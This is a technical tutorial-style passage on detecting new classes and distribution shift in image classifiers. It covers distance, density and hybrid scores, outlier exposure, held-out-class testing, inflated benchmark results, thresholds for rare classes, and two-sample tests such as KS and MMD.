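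$$(1-c)\,\lVert a-b\rVert \;\le\; \bigl\lVert \bigl(a+g(a)\bigr)-\bigl(b+g(b)\bigr)\bigr\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert a-b\rVert$$

The left-hand side prevents feature collapse. A block would need a correction of −*x*₂ to discard the second measurement in the plane, and that correction changes exactly as fast as *x*₂. With *c* = 0.9, the block can remove at most nine tenths of the difference, so the centre of R stays at least 0.6 units from the centre of the dogs. If the block shrinks the dogs' variation in that direction by the same factor, R is still six standard deviations away, and Mahalanobis distance would detect it as easily as before.

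SNGP also replaces the usual output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The variance of its logits increases with distance from the training features, which brings the class probabilities closer together. The earlier experiment with two flattened clouds showed that this layer is not enough by itself.

Two related methods apply the same idea differently. DUQ, or deterministic uncertainty quantification, learns a centre for each class and gives each class a score that shrinks towards zero as the input's features move away from that centre. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores can all be low at once, which happens when the features are far from every centre. During training, a penalty discourages the network from reacting too little or too much to small changes in the input. DDU, or deep deterministic uncertainty, keeps an ordinary softmax classifier but limits the weights of its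 residual blocks as SNGP does. After training, engineers fit a Gaussian to the features of each class. Low feature density under these Gaussians indicates an unfamiliar input, while high entropy in the softmax probabilities indicates ambiguity between known classes.

Limiting the weights can give only a weak guarantee in a deep network. With *c* = 0.5, each block preserves at least half the distance between two inputs, but ten blocks in a row may preserve only about a thousandth of it. For images, this distance is also measured in pixel values. A bright and a dark photograph of the same dog may differ more in pixel values than photographs of a dog and a wolf, so preserving these distances does not necessarily make new classes stand out.

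Engineers who cannot retrain a network can look for the lost information in its earlier layers, which keep more of the geometry of the input. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested this with a distance score for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Adding measurements from the last three convolutional layers they monitored to the final features raised the AUROC on far sets from 0.835 to 0.900 but lowered it on near sets from 0.796 to 0.771. The earlier layers encode colours, edges and fine textures, which photographs of a similar new class share with those of the known classes.

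### Why a better density model can detect worse

A density model estimates $p_{\text{known}}(x)$, how common inputs like $x$ are in the training data, and a detector flags inputs where this density is low. Mahalanobis distance is a simple example, corresponding to one Gaussian per class. More complex models learn the density of whole images. They can keep information that doesn't help tell cats from dogs, so in principle they could avoid feature collapse.

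However, Li and colleagues argue that a density model estimates the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input belongs to a new class depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{known}}(x)}$$

and a model of the known data supplies only the denominator. Flagging inputs with low density amounts to assuming that $p_{\text{new}}$ is the same everywhere. This assumption also depends on how one measures the inputs. Replacing a length by its logarithm changes the densities and can change which inputs have the lowest, but the ratio stays the same.

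They give an example with a single measurement. Known inputs are normally distributed around 0 and new ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model for the known data is centred at 0, so it flags inputs far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred at a huge negative number fits the known data very badly, but it flags the largest inputs because it gives them the lowest density. Its AUROC is 0.921, the best possible here. The bad model does better because the new class happens to lie in the direction in which that model's density falls. If the new class were centred at −2, the bad model's AUROC would be 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855. The example shows that fitting the known data better need not improve detection of a particular class, but it gives no reason to prefer bad models in general.

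Li and colleagues observed the same effect with real features. They fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class using the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all features as independent and equally variable. The model's fit to known images grew worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. A likely reason is that Mahalanobis distance gives great weight to features that normally vary very little, and many of these are irrelevant to the new classes.

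Models of whole images gave mixed results too. The researchers trained normalizing flows, a type of neural density model, on photographs of faces and used CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. The flows that fitted the faces worst detected the unknown images poorly, but as the fit improved, the AUROC eventually declined. The researchers also tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, trained on ImageNet. Its error when removing noise detected iNaturalist photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures. The model often reconstructed textures accurately despite never training on them, so a low error was not evidence that an image was familiar.

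This is difficult partly because a density model reflects differences its users may not care about. Li and colleagues imagine training data with a thousand dog breeds and ten cat breeds. If cats and dogs are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that learns these frequencies rates ordinary dogs as much more unusual than cats. An engineer looking for other species would do better with a model that treats all dogs as one group.

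### Three outlier clusters around two half-moons

Whether to use distance or output scores depends on where a new class lies. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, using two known classes shaped like interlocking half-moons and three clusters of outliers, A, B and C. They trained a small classifier on the half-moons and applied four detectors to the outliers.

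Mahalanobis distance detected only cluster A, which lay far from all the known data. The researchers fitted one Gaussian to the features of both half-moons, so an outlier could lie well away from both classes and still fall inside the region it covered. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each class, as the usual method does, might have detected more outliers.

The second detector used principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the main directions of variation in each class, reconstructs an input's features from those directions alone, and measures the error. This error is similar to the residual in ViM, but uses separate directions for each class. The detector caught A and B because neither fitted either half-moon's pattern of variation. An outlier that lies along a class's main directions has a small reconstruction error however unusual it is, much as P has no residual in the plane.

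Softmax confidence detected outliers on or near the decision boundary, where the classifier gave the two half-moons similar probabilities. The fourth detector flagged an input if its nearest neighbours in the training data had different labels. It detected only C, whose neighbours came from both classes. Unlike the nearest-neighbour distance described above, this detector ignores how far away the neighbours are, so it accepts an outlier at any distance if its neighbours all come from one half-moon.

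No single detector found all three clusters. With thresholds that accepted 95% of known points, softmax confidence combined with Mahalanobis distance detected 62.7% of the outliers, and PCA combined with neighbour labels detected 95.9%. All four together detected 99.5%. The researchers placed the clusters to show how the detectors differ, so these percentages don't indicate how often a combination would succeed in practice.

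A more recent score has the same limitation as softmax confidence. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, train a network to express its output as a length multiplied by a direction. The direction should have length one, and the score measures how far its length is from one. On a dataset of two half-moons, high scores were concentrated near the decision boundary. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the average AUROC over near and far out-of-distribution sets was 0.850, or 0.894 when training included blends of images from different classes. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.910.

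### Combining distances with the classifier's outputs

A hybrid score, such as ViM, combines a distance with the classifier's logits or probabilities. In the plane, suppose only the first measurement is available and a detector flags animals for which it is within 0.23 of zero or more than 3.96 from zero. The first condition flags uncertain predictions and the second flags distant animals. Each wrongly flags 2.5% of cats and dogs. Together they flag 98% of P, 18% of Q and 5% of R. The hybrid detects P, which softmax confidence missed completely, but it flags less of Q than softmax confidence did because the two conditions share the allowance for false alarms. It does not help with R, because both conditions use the first measurement, which does not distinguish R from the dogs.

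Results on photographs follow a similar pattern. Kaur and colleagues combined their scores for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. At the usual 95% threshold, the combination flagged 83% of house numbers, compared with 32% for softmax confidence and 53% for Mahalanobis distance. On four CIFAR-100 classes, including bees and roads, chosen to resemble the known ones, it flagged 51%, compared with 38% for each score alone. With another network, it did slightly worse on those four classes than softmax confidence. The researchers used some of the unknown images to choose the combination's weights, which makes such gains look larger than they would be for an unforeseen class.

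Li and colleagues put Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence on the same scale and added them. The combined score helped some networks detect textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist photographs or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat the two simple scores either. When a new class has the same features as a known one, it also has the same logits, so combining features and logits cannot separate the two classes.

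Two hybrid methods from 2026 nevertheless improve on distance alone. Yahiaoui and colleagues divide the training examples of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster. The ranges for each cluster form a box. The score for a new input is the number of its features that fall outside the best-fitting box of the predicted class. A second version averages this number over all classes, giving more weight to those to which the classifier assigns a higher probability. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the averaging raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.786 on near sets and from 0.918 to 0.951 on far sets. These results beat all five scores in the earlier comparison, but SCALE, which adjusts the network's activations instead of measuring distances, scored higher, at 0.814 and 0.965.

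Pasarkar and Dieng instead use the Vendi Novelty Score, which is based on the Vendi Score, a measure of how diverse a set of examples is. For each of the most probable classes, their method estimates how much the class's diversity would increase if the new input joined it, using only the main direction of the class's features. It then adds up these increases, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, and can subtract a similar measure for the whole training set. The researchers chose the method's settings using images of random noise as stand-ins for unknown inputs, so they did not tune it on the test classes.

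The next table gives average results for three networks with ImageNet as the known classes. The last column is for SSB-Hard, the harder of the two near sets.

| Score | AUROC, all sets | FPR@95, all sets | FPR@95, SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.817 | 60% | 81% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.791 | 53% | 89% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 0.868 | 45% | 83% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 0.885 | 39% | 76% |

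Much of the improvement seems to come from using the classifier's probabilities. When Pasarkar and Dieng added the same weighting to relative Mahalanobis++, its average AUROC rose from 0.868 to 0.883, almost as high as their own method's.

The Vendi Novelty Score is much faster than relative Mahalanobis++. With ResNet-50, it takes 0.8 milliseconds per image, including the classification itself, compared with 65 milliseconds. Part of that difference may be avoidable, since a detector with one covariance matrix for all classes can rescale the features once rather than once per class. The Vendi Novelty Score also performed about as well with 1% of the training data as with all of it, which would help a hospital that can't keep every patient's record. But it accepted about three quarters of the images in SSB-Hard.

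## Tuning and testing the detector before deployment

Most of the scores described so far work without examples of unknown inputs, but many teams have such examples, called outliers, or can collect some. A wildlife reserve, for instance, can find photographs of animals that aren't on its classifier's list. Engineers can use outliers to train the classifier, tune the detection score or test the finished detector. In each case, a detector that does well on these outliers may still do poorly on the new class that appears after deployment.

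### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss. For known examples *x* with label *y*, and outliers *x′* with no label, the network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

where *K* is the number of known classes and β sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when the network gives all the known classes equal probability. With two classes, an outlier with a confidence of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with a confidence of 0.9997 costs 4.0.

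In the plane of cats and dogs, suppose engineers train the classifier with rabbits from cluster R, around (2, 6), as outliers. A classifier with log-odds of $4x_1 - \tfrac43 x_2$ for "dog" has a confidence of exactly 0.5 at the centre of R, as intended. But it now uses the second measurement, which carries no information about cats and dogs, so its error rate on them rises from 2.3% to 2.9%. If a worn lens then shifted every animal up by three units, the error rate would rise to 8.7%, while the original classifier's would stay at 2.3%. The training also makes a new class on the opposite side of the dogs harder to detect, because the log-odds of "dog" at (2, −6) rise from 8 to 16.

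Li and colleagues found both problems in a real network. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with outlier exposure and three times without. The outliers were photographs from a collection called TIN-597, and β was 0.5. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six sets of new classes. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike the outlier photographs.

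The researchers then tested the same networks on known classes under covariate shift. They used two other collections of photographs that contain CIFAR-10's classes, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and sensor noise. The drop in accuracy of more than 10% mentioned earlier was on these inputs, but accuracy also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The experiment covers one network, one set of outliers and one value of β, and a smaller β might reduce accuracy less. Still, a team that uses outlier exposure should measure its effect on accuracy for altered images of known classes as well as its effect on detection.

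Engineers can instead add an "other" class and train the classifier to choose it for outliers. How well this works depends on where the outliers lie. If the "other" class in the plane consists of rabbits from cluster Q, around (0, 6), and all three groups are equally common and equally spread out, the best classifier chooses the class with the nearest centre. It labels a rabbit at the centre of R as "other", because that point is two units from the centre of Q and six from the centre of the dogs. But it labels a rabbit at the centre of P, (6, 0), as a dog.

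Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. When tested on images from the remaining classes, it classified bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An "other" class is reasonable when engineers know roughly what the unknown inputs will be, such as empty frames from a wildlife camera. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic for problems such as autonomous driving, where the unknown objects are different each time.

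### Holding out known classes

The most direct way to estimate how a detector will handle a new class is to pretend that some of the known classes are new. Suppose the reserve's camera distinguishes 20 species. Its engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the species into five groups of four. Some groups should contain species that resemble others on the list, and some should contain species that don't.
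2. Remove two groups and train the classifier on the remaining twelve species. Use one of the removed groups to choose the detector's settings, and keep the other for the final score.
3. Set the threshold using pictures of the twelve species that were not used in training.
4. Measure how many pictures the detector flags in the scoring group, among ordinary pictures of the twelve species, and among darker, blurrier or otherwise altered pictures of them.
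5. Repeat until every group has been the scoring group once, and report the worst result along with the average.

To test the detector, engineers have to remove whole classes from the training set. If even a few pictures of lynxes remain under their own label, the classifier learns what lynxes look like, and the test no longer resembles the arrival of a new species. The test also needs altered pictures of known species. With only clean ones, engineers could see that a detector flags 90% of the pictures of held-out species but miss that it also flags 60% of the pictures of foxes taken at night.

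Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, removing a random 40% of the classes from a dataset of wildlife-camera photographs and from one of house numbers, and treating the removed classes as new. For CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes are grouped into broader categories, they trained networks to recognise the categories but left one class in each out of the training data. Images from the omitted classes look unfamiliar, but one of the network's labels is still correct for them, so a new-class detector should ideally accept them.

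A test on held-out classes can be misleading if the network's pretraining images included those classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks with ImageNet as the known classes, and found a sudden jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD's images come. These networks were about as accurate on the known classes as other strong networks. The overlap may be harmless if the new class is a species that is absent from the reserve's list but common on the internet, because the deployed network will have the same advantage. However, it makes the test too easy if the detector is meant to find a disease that doesn't exist yet.

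Even a careful test with held-out classes differs from deployment. The test classifier is trained on twelve species and the deployed one on twenty, so the two networks learn different features. CLIP accepted a steeply rising share of unknown images as the list of known classes grew, so a test with fewer known classes may overestimate the detection rate. But a network trained to separate more classes may also learn features that help detect new ones. The results are best treated as a rough guide to which detectors fail badly, not as a forecast of the exact detection rate.

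### Why the tuning and scoring groups must differ

Researchers often tune a detector on half of the images in an outlier set and score it on the other half. This prevents the detector from succeeding by memorising particular images, but the detector can still learn to recognise that outlier set. For example, if most of the outliers are close-ups of plants, a detector that reacts to leaves will do very well on both halves but may be useless for a new species of deer.

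Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this matters by comparing two protocols. They split the known validation images into halves *A* and *B*, and split each outlier set *t* into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. In the within protocol, they fit the detector on *A* and $t_a$. In the hold-out protocol, they fit it on *A* and the corresponding halves of all the other outlier sets, so it has never seen set *t*. Both protocols score the detector on the same images, *B* and $t_b$. The average gap in AUROC over the *T* outlier sets is what they call the inflation:

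$$I = \frac1T\sum_{t}\bigl[\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}(t) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{hold-out}}(t)\bigr]$$

The experiments used 11 public networks trained on ImageNet, with five outlier sets, and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100 for the study, with six outlier sets. The table gives average AUROCs. VarRatio, in the top row, is a distance score with no settings to tune, so its result is the same under both protocols.

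| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, usual result | ImageNet, outlier set held out | CIFAR-100, usual result | CIFAR-100, outlier set held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.8913 | 0.8913 | 0.8084 | 0.8084 |
| One constant, chosen on a standard validation set | 0.8940 | 0.8941 | 0.8074 | 0.8073 |
| Weights for 13 detection scores | 0.9209 | 0.9015 | 0.8523 | 0.8042 |
| Linear fit on all the features | 0.9891 | 0.9165 | 0.9451 | 0.7470 |

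The linear fit on the features is almost perfect on ImageNet under the usual protocol, but most of its advantage disappears when the outlier set is held out. It still beats VarRatio there, so it learned something general from the other four outlier sets. On CIFAR-100, with the outlier set held out, it does much worse than VarRatio. A team that followed the usual protocol on CIFAR-100 would therefore choose the linear fit and deploy a worse detector than VarRatio, which needs no outliers.

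The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. The linear fit's FPR@95 on ImageNet was 5% under the within protocol and 35% under the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 26% to 80%, compared with 73% for VarRatio.

Ordinary overfitting, in which a model has too many parameters for its data, does not explain these results. Lee and Kang replaced the 13 weights with small neural networks of increasing size, up to about 540,000 parameters. The usual ImageNet result rose from 0.921 to 0.934, while the held-out result stayed close to 0.90. Inflation was about twice as high for the linear fit on the features as for the largest of these networks, although the linear fit has far fewer parameters.

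A geometric argument explains the gap better. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average known input to the average input in outlier set *t*, measured in standard deviations. A linear detector fitted on that set measures inputs along $\Delta_t$ and benefits from its full length. A detector fitted on the other sets measures along their average direction. If that direction makes an angle $\theta_t$ with $\Delta_t$, the separation is only $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$, so the loss is

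$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

For example, suppose an outlier set lies three standard deviations from the known data, and the other sets lie on average in a direction 60° away. The within protocol gives a separation of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98, while the hold-out protocol gives 1.5 and 0.86. Across 274 combinations of ImageNet network and type of input, the values from this formula had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured gaps. Engineers can compute these values from the data used for fitting.

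The angle depends on the detector's inputs. Lee and Kang gave one linear detector the distances from an input to every class centre in a fixed order, and gave another the same distances sorted from smallest to largest. Only the detector with the fixed order can learn that a particular outlier set tends to lie near, for example, terriers and baskets. Its inflation was 0.083 on ImageNet and 0.168 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.031 and 0.068 for the detector with sorted distances. Detectors that cannot distinguish the known classes are therefore safer to tune, because they have less opportunity to learn where one group of outliers lies.

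Fitting the detector on more kinds of outliers helps, but only partly. For the detector with distances in a fixed order, the held-out AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.67 with one outlier set to 0.76 with five. It was still rising, but remained well below the 0.93 reached under the within protocol. On ImageNet, the held-out AUROC rose from 0.85 with one set to 0.90 with four. A team with five groups of outliers should fit on as many as it can spare, but still needs an unused group for testing.

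The single constant is the exception in the table. Lee and Kang used a score that takes the smallest class distance and subtracts a constant times the variance of the class distances. They chose the constant on the validation set from the OpenOOD test suite. The usual and held-out results were practically equal, so choosing one number this way seems safe, although the comparison isn't completely clean because the validation set is also one of the test sets in each benchmark. Choosing the constant on the same outlier set used for scoring inflated the AUROC by 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-100. With the constant tuned on the validation set, the score was only 0.003 better than VarRatio on ImageNet and slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

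A constant chosen for one network may not suit another. Two ResNet-50 networks that were trained differently had best constants of 0.076 and 0.0073 on the same outlier set. Engineers therefore need to tune again after retraining. Tuning on held-out known classes has the same problem, because each split requires a separate network. When Lee and Kang tried a method of this kind on CIFAR-100, the constant varied by a factor of about ten depending on which classes they removed, and the resulting detector did worse than VarRatio. Held-out classes may therefore be more useful for testing a detector than for tuning it, and a score without settings is a sensible choice when there are no other outliers to tune on.

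### Contaminated benchmarks and a harder test

Public outlier sets save the work of collecting new images, but some of them contain images of known classes. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, it counts as an error. If a tenth of an outlier set showed known classes, a detector that made no mistakes on the rest would still have an FPR@95 of 9.5%. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD were created partly to avoid this problem, and every image in them was inspected.

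Even curated sets come from different collections than the known images, so a detector may pick up differences in style. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this with Fi-ImageNet-1k, which consists of photographs from ImageNet's validation set. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 photographs in that set and left 2,597 without any of the thousand labels. Its annotators marked 474 of them as showing no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 as uncertain.

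Two annotators examined each of the 2,597 photographs independently. They had a description written by a language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that an image-text model ranked closest, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label. A third annotator joined them to discuss any disagreement. The annotators accepted a photograph only if they could name what it showed and no ImageNet class was visible in it. One accepted photograph shows a freshwater fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

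Of the photographs checked, 655 qualified, showing 522 different things. Another 962 contained a known class, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980. Of the 474 photographs that ReImageNet had marked as outside the list, 197 contained a known class. People who know the classes well can evidently disagree about whether an image is new, so a team building its own test set should expect to check the labels more than once.

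Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each of eight networks trained on ImageNet labels. They measured FPR@95, the share of new-class images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images. The lowest was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, with the relative Mahalanobis++ score. With a ResNet-50, the best detector accepted 80.2% of the new images. For eight image-text models such as CLIP, they tested seven scores based on the names of the known classes, and the best score for each model accepted between 71.8% and 87.0% of the new images.

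Adding negative labels helped the image-text models, and the choice of labels mattered a great deal:

| Negative labels | Average FPR@95 over eight models |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 77.8% |
| WordNet words unlike the known names | 74.6% |
| Outlier categories suggested by a language model (EOE) | 70.2% |
| About 20 close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
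| The correct names of the new classes | 13.8% |

The last row requires knowing the new classes in advance, so it is not a usable detector. It does show that these models can distinguish most of the new images from known ones when given the right names. The close relatives come closest to those names, which suggests that developers should focus on listing things similar to the known classes.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is far harder than earlier curated tests. EVA02-L, with the best detector for each test set, had an FPR@95 of 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Fi-ImageNet-1k has only 655 images, but the sampling error on its result is less than 4 percentage points either way, far too small to explain the gap.

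Part of the difference arises because ImageNet's labellers had already mistaken every photograph in the set for a known class, so the set is full of close resemblances. ImageNet's training images were labelled in a similar way and probably include similar mistakes, in which case the networks learned some of the wrong labels. A typical new class may well be easier to detect. But the researchers used the test images to pick the best of 21 detectors, which a team waiting for an unknown class cannot do. The set also has hardly more than one photograph of each new thing, so it can't show how well a detector would find a cluster.

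### Testing for ordinary mistakes as well

A deployed classifier also mislabels some inputs from known classes, and users want to avoid those errors too. Jaeger and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that separate groups of researchers were working on the two problems with different measures and rarely compared their methods. They also objected that tests of out-of-distribution detection count a flag on a misclassified known input as a false alarm, even though the flag prevents an error. They compared methods from several fields under many kinds of shift, and plain softmax confidence was the best overall. Many newer scores have appeared since, but this result is still a good reason to include softmax confidence in every test.

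Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. To compute it, engineers accept the input with the highest confidence, then the top two, and so on, calculate the share of errors among the accepted inputs each time, and average these shares. Suppose that, in the earlier AUROC example of ten digit images, the classifier labels all six known digits correctly and all four zeros wrongly, because it has no class for zero. Accepting the images from highest to lowest confidence gives error shares of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 2/6, 2/7, 3/8, 3/9 and 4/10, so the AURC is 0.25. If all the known digits had higher confidence than all the zeros, it would be 0.11. For tests that focus on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving out the known inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so that a detector is neither rewarded nor penalised for flagging them.

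One score may not be ideal for both jobs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use two scores with separate thresholds. Their system accepts a prediction only if one score indicates that the input belongs to a known class and the other indicates that the label is likely to be right. They then measure precision, the share of accepted predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. Their measure DS-F1 combines these for the best pair of thresholds:

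$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\text{thresholds}} \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In one example, separate tests lead to different conclusions about two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and the other with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits, but its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes on known classes. The standard network did better on the joint measures.

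On the OpenOOD test sets, adding a specialised detection score to softmax confidence gave clear gains for far sets but very little for near ones. This agrees with the results for distance scores, and the measure used here, DS-F1, also counts ordinary mistakes. DS-F1 somewhat favours two scores over one, because a system with two can always set one threshold so low that it has no effect. It also uses the best thresholds for the test data, which nobody knows in advance.

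DS-F1 also depends on how common the new class is in the test, which is a more serious problem for a team looking for a new class. Suppose 500 of 100,000 inputs come from a new class and the classifier labels all the others correctly. Accepting every input gives a precision of 0.995, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.997. A detector that flags 5% of known inputs cannot have a recall above 0.95, so its F1 cannot exceed 0.974 even if it catches every new-class input. It therefore scores lower than using no detector. DS-F1 suits someone who wants as many correct predictions as possible, but it gives almost no weight to a rare new class, such as a rare disease.

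### Setting a threshold when the new class is rare

To set a threshold, engineers run the detector on known-class inputs that they have not used for training or tuning. They sort the scores and choose the threshold that accepts the share of these inputs they want. With 1,000 inputs and a 95% target, the threshold depends on the 50 most unusual inputs, and the true false alarm rate will typically differ from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points. With a 99.9% target, the threshold would depend on a single input, so a team that wants this few false alarms needs tens of thousands of known inputs to set it reliably.

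The share of flags that are right depends on three numbers. If a share α of all inputs comes from the new class, and the detector flags a share *d* of those inputs and a share *r* of known ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\alpha d}{\alpha d + (1-\alpha)\,r}$$

The best FPR@95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues found for a network trained on ImageNet labels was 64.4%, which means that a threshold accepting 95% of known inputs also accepted 64.4% of new-class inputs. If 500 of 100,000 inputs came from a new class, a detector with these rates would flag 178 of them, along with 4,975 of the 99,500 known inputs. Only 3.5% of its 5,153 flags would be correct, and it would miss the other 322 new-class inputs.

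These flagged inputs are still about seven times as likely to belong to the new class as inputs picked at random. A reviewer would have to check about 29 of them to find one real case, compared with 200 random inputs. Whether that is acceptable depends on the work each check involves. Checking 29 photographs takes a few minutes, but ordering 29 extra medical tests for every real case may be impractical.

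The next table changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | New-class inputs flagged | Known inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 178 | 4,975 | 3.5% |
| A worn camera doubles the false alarms | 178 | 9,950 | 1.8% |
| FPR@95 of 16.9%, as on NINCO | 416 | 4,975 | 7.7% |
| Every new-class input flagged | 500 | 4,975 | 9.1% |
| New class makes up 5% of inputs | 1,780 | 4,750 | 27% |

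At this threshold, the detector wrongly flags 5% of known inputs, or nearly 5,000 inputs. Even if it detected every new-class input, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. The 95% threshold is a convention for comparing methods, and engineers have no particular reason to use it in deployment.

A team could instead set the threshold by the number of inputs that people can review. If reviewers can check 200 of the 100,000 inputs, the detector should flag no more than about 0.2% of the known ones. For half of its flags to be correct, a detector that catches 35.6% of the new class could flag at most 0.18% of known inputs. But a stricter threshold also catches fewer new-class inputs.

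The share of new-class inputs that a strict threshold catches depends on the class. In the plane, a Mahalanobis detector with a threshold that accepts 99.9% of cats and dogs still flags about 99% of the rabbits in R. If 500 of 100,000 animals were rabbits, about five out of six flags would be correct. At the same threshold, the detector could miss almost all of a class that overlaps the known ones, such as a new dog breed. Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 gives the detection rate when 99.9% of known inputs are accepted, so engineers should measure that rate on the held-out classes at the threshold they intend to use. If the rate is too low, it may be better to keep a looser threshold and pool the evidence from many inputs.

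## Testing a batch of unlabelled inputs for a new class

A new class may noticeably change a batch of inputs even when a detector that checks inputs one at a time misses most of those from the new class. Engineers can use a two-sample test to compare the batch with a reference batch of known-class inputs. The test measures how much the two batches differ and gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both batches come from the same distribution. If engineers raise an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, about one in twenty unchanged batches will cause a false alarm.

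A permutation test gives a p-value for almost any measure of difference between two batches. Engineers pool the batches, shuffle them, split them into batches of the original sizes, and recompute the difference, repeating this many times. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the original one, the p-value is about 0.01.

The reference inputs should not come from the training set. Networks are often more confident on their training examples than on other inputs, so the test could raise a false alarm over ordinary photographs of cats and dogs. Seldon gives the same advice in the documentation for Alibi Detect, its open-source monitoring library.

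### Choosing what to compare

A test on raw pixels has to find a difference among thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant. Engineers therefore usually reduce each input to a few numbers before testing, but the test can then detect only new classes that change those numbers.

The simplest test compares how often the classifier predicts each label in the two batches, ignoring its confidence. A test on the full softmax output also detects changes in the probabilities that leave the labels the same. An uncertainty score such as entropy reduces the output to one number, which is easy to test but doesn't show which class the classifier chose. Features and distance scores can contain differences that don't affect the outputs, such as a difference in the second measurement in the plane of cats and dogs.

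Tests on a deployed classifier's outputs are known as black-box shift detection. Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced the method in 2018 for label shift, a change in the class proportions. Such a change is guaranteed to alter the proportions of predicted labels if the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often each class receives each label, is invertible. In the plane, 97.7% of dogs and 2.3% of cats are labelled "dog", so if dogs rise from 50% to 80% of the animals, "dog" labels rise from 50% to about 79%. The guarantee does not extend to new classes, because their inputs could receive the known labels in exactly the usual proportions.

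### Four kinds of test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per input, such as entropy. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(z)$ and $F_{\text{dep}}(z)$ be the shares of reference and deployment inputs that score at most *z*. The test uses the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_z \left|F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{dep}}(z)\right|$$

In a KS test on two batches of 1,000 inputs each, a gap of about 0.061 gives a p-value of 0.05. If a new class makes up a share α of the deployment batch and nothing else changes, the gap between the true distributions cannot exceed α. The test will therefore usually miss a new class that makes up 5% of the batch, however strange its inputs are.

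A softmax output with ten classes needs ten KS tests. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.005. This raises the required gap from 0.061 to 0.077, and a thousand classes would raise it to 0.103. Because the gap grows very slowly with the number of tests, the correction reduces sensitivity less than the stricter threshold suggests.

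Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares several numbers at once. It uses a similarity function *k* that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{ref},\text{ref}) + \overline{k}(\text{dep},\text{dep}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{ref},\text{dep})$$

Each bar denotes an average over pairs of inputs. The result is zero if inputs are as similar across the two batches as within them. A new-class cluster raises the middle term because its inputs lie close together. But if the known classes stay the same, a cluster with share α produces only α² times the squared discrepancy of a batch made up entirely of the new class, or 1/400 of it when α is 5%.

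For predicted labels, engineers can use a chi-squared test, which compares each label's count in each batch with the count expected if both batches had the same label proportions.

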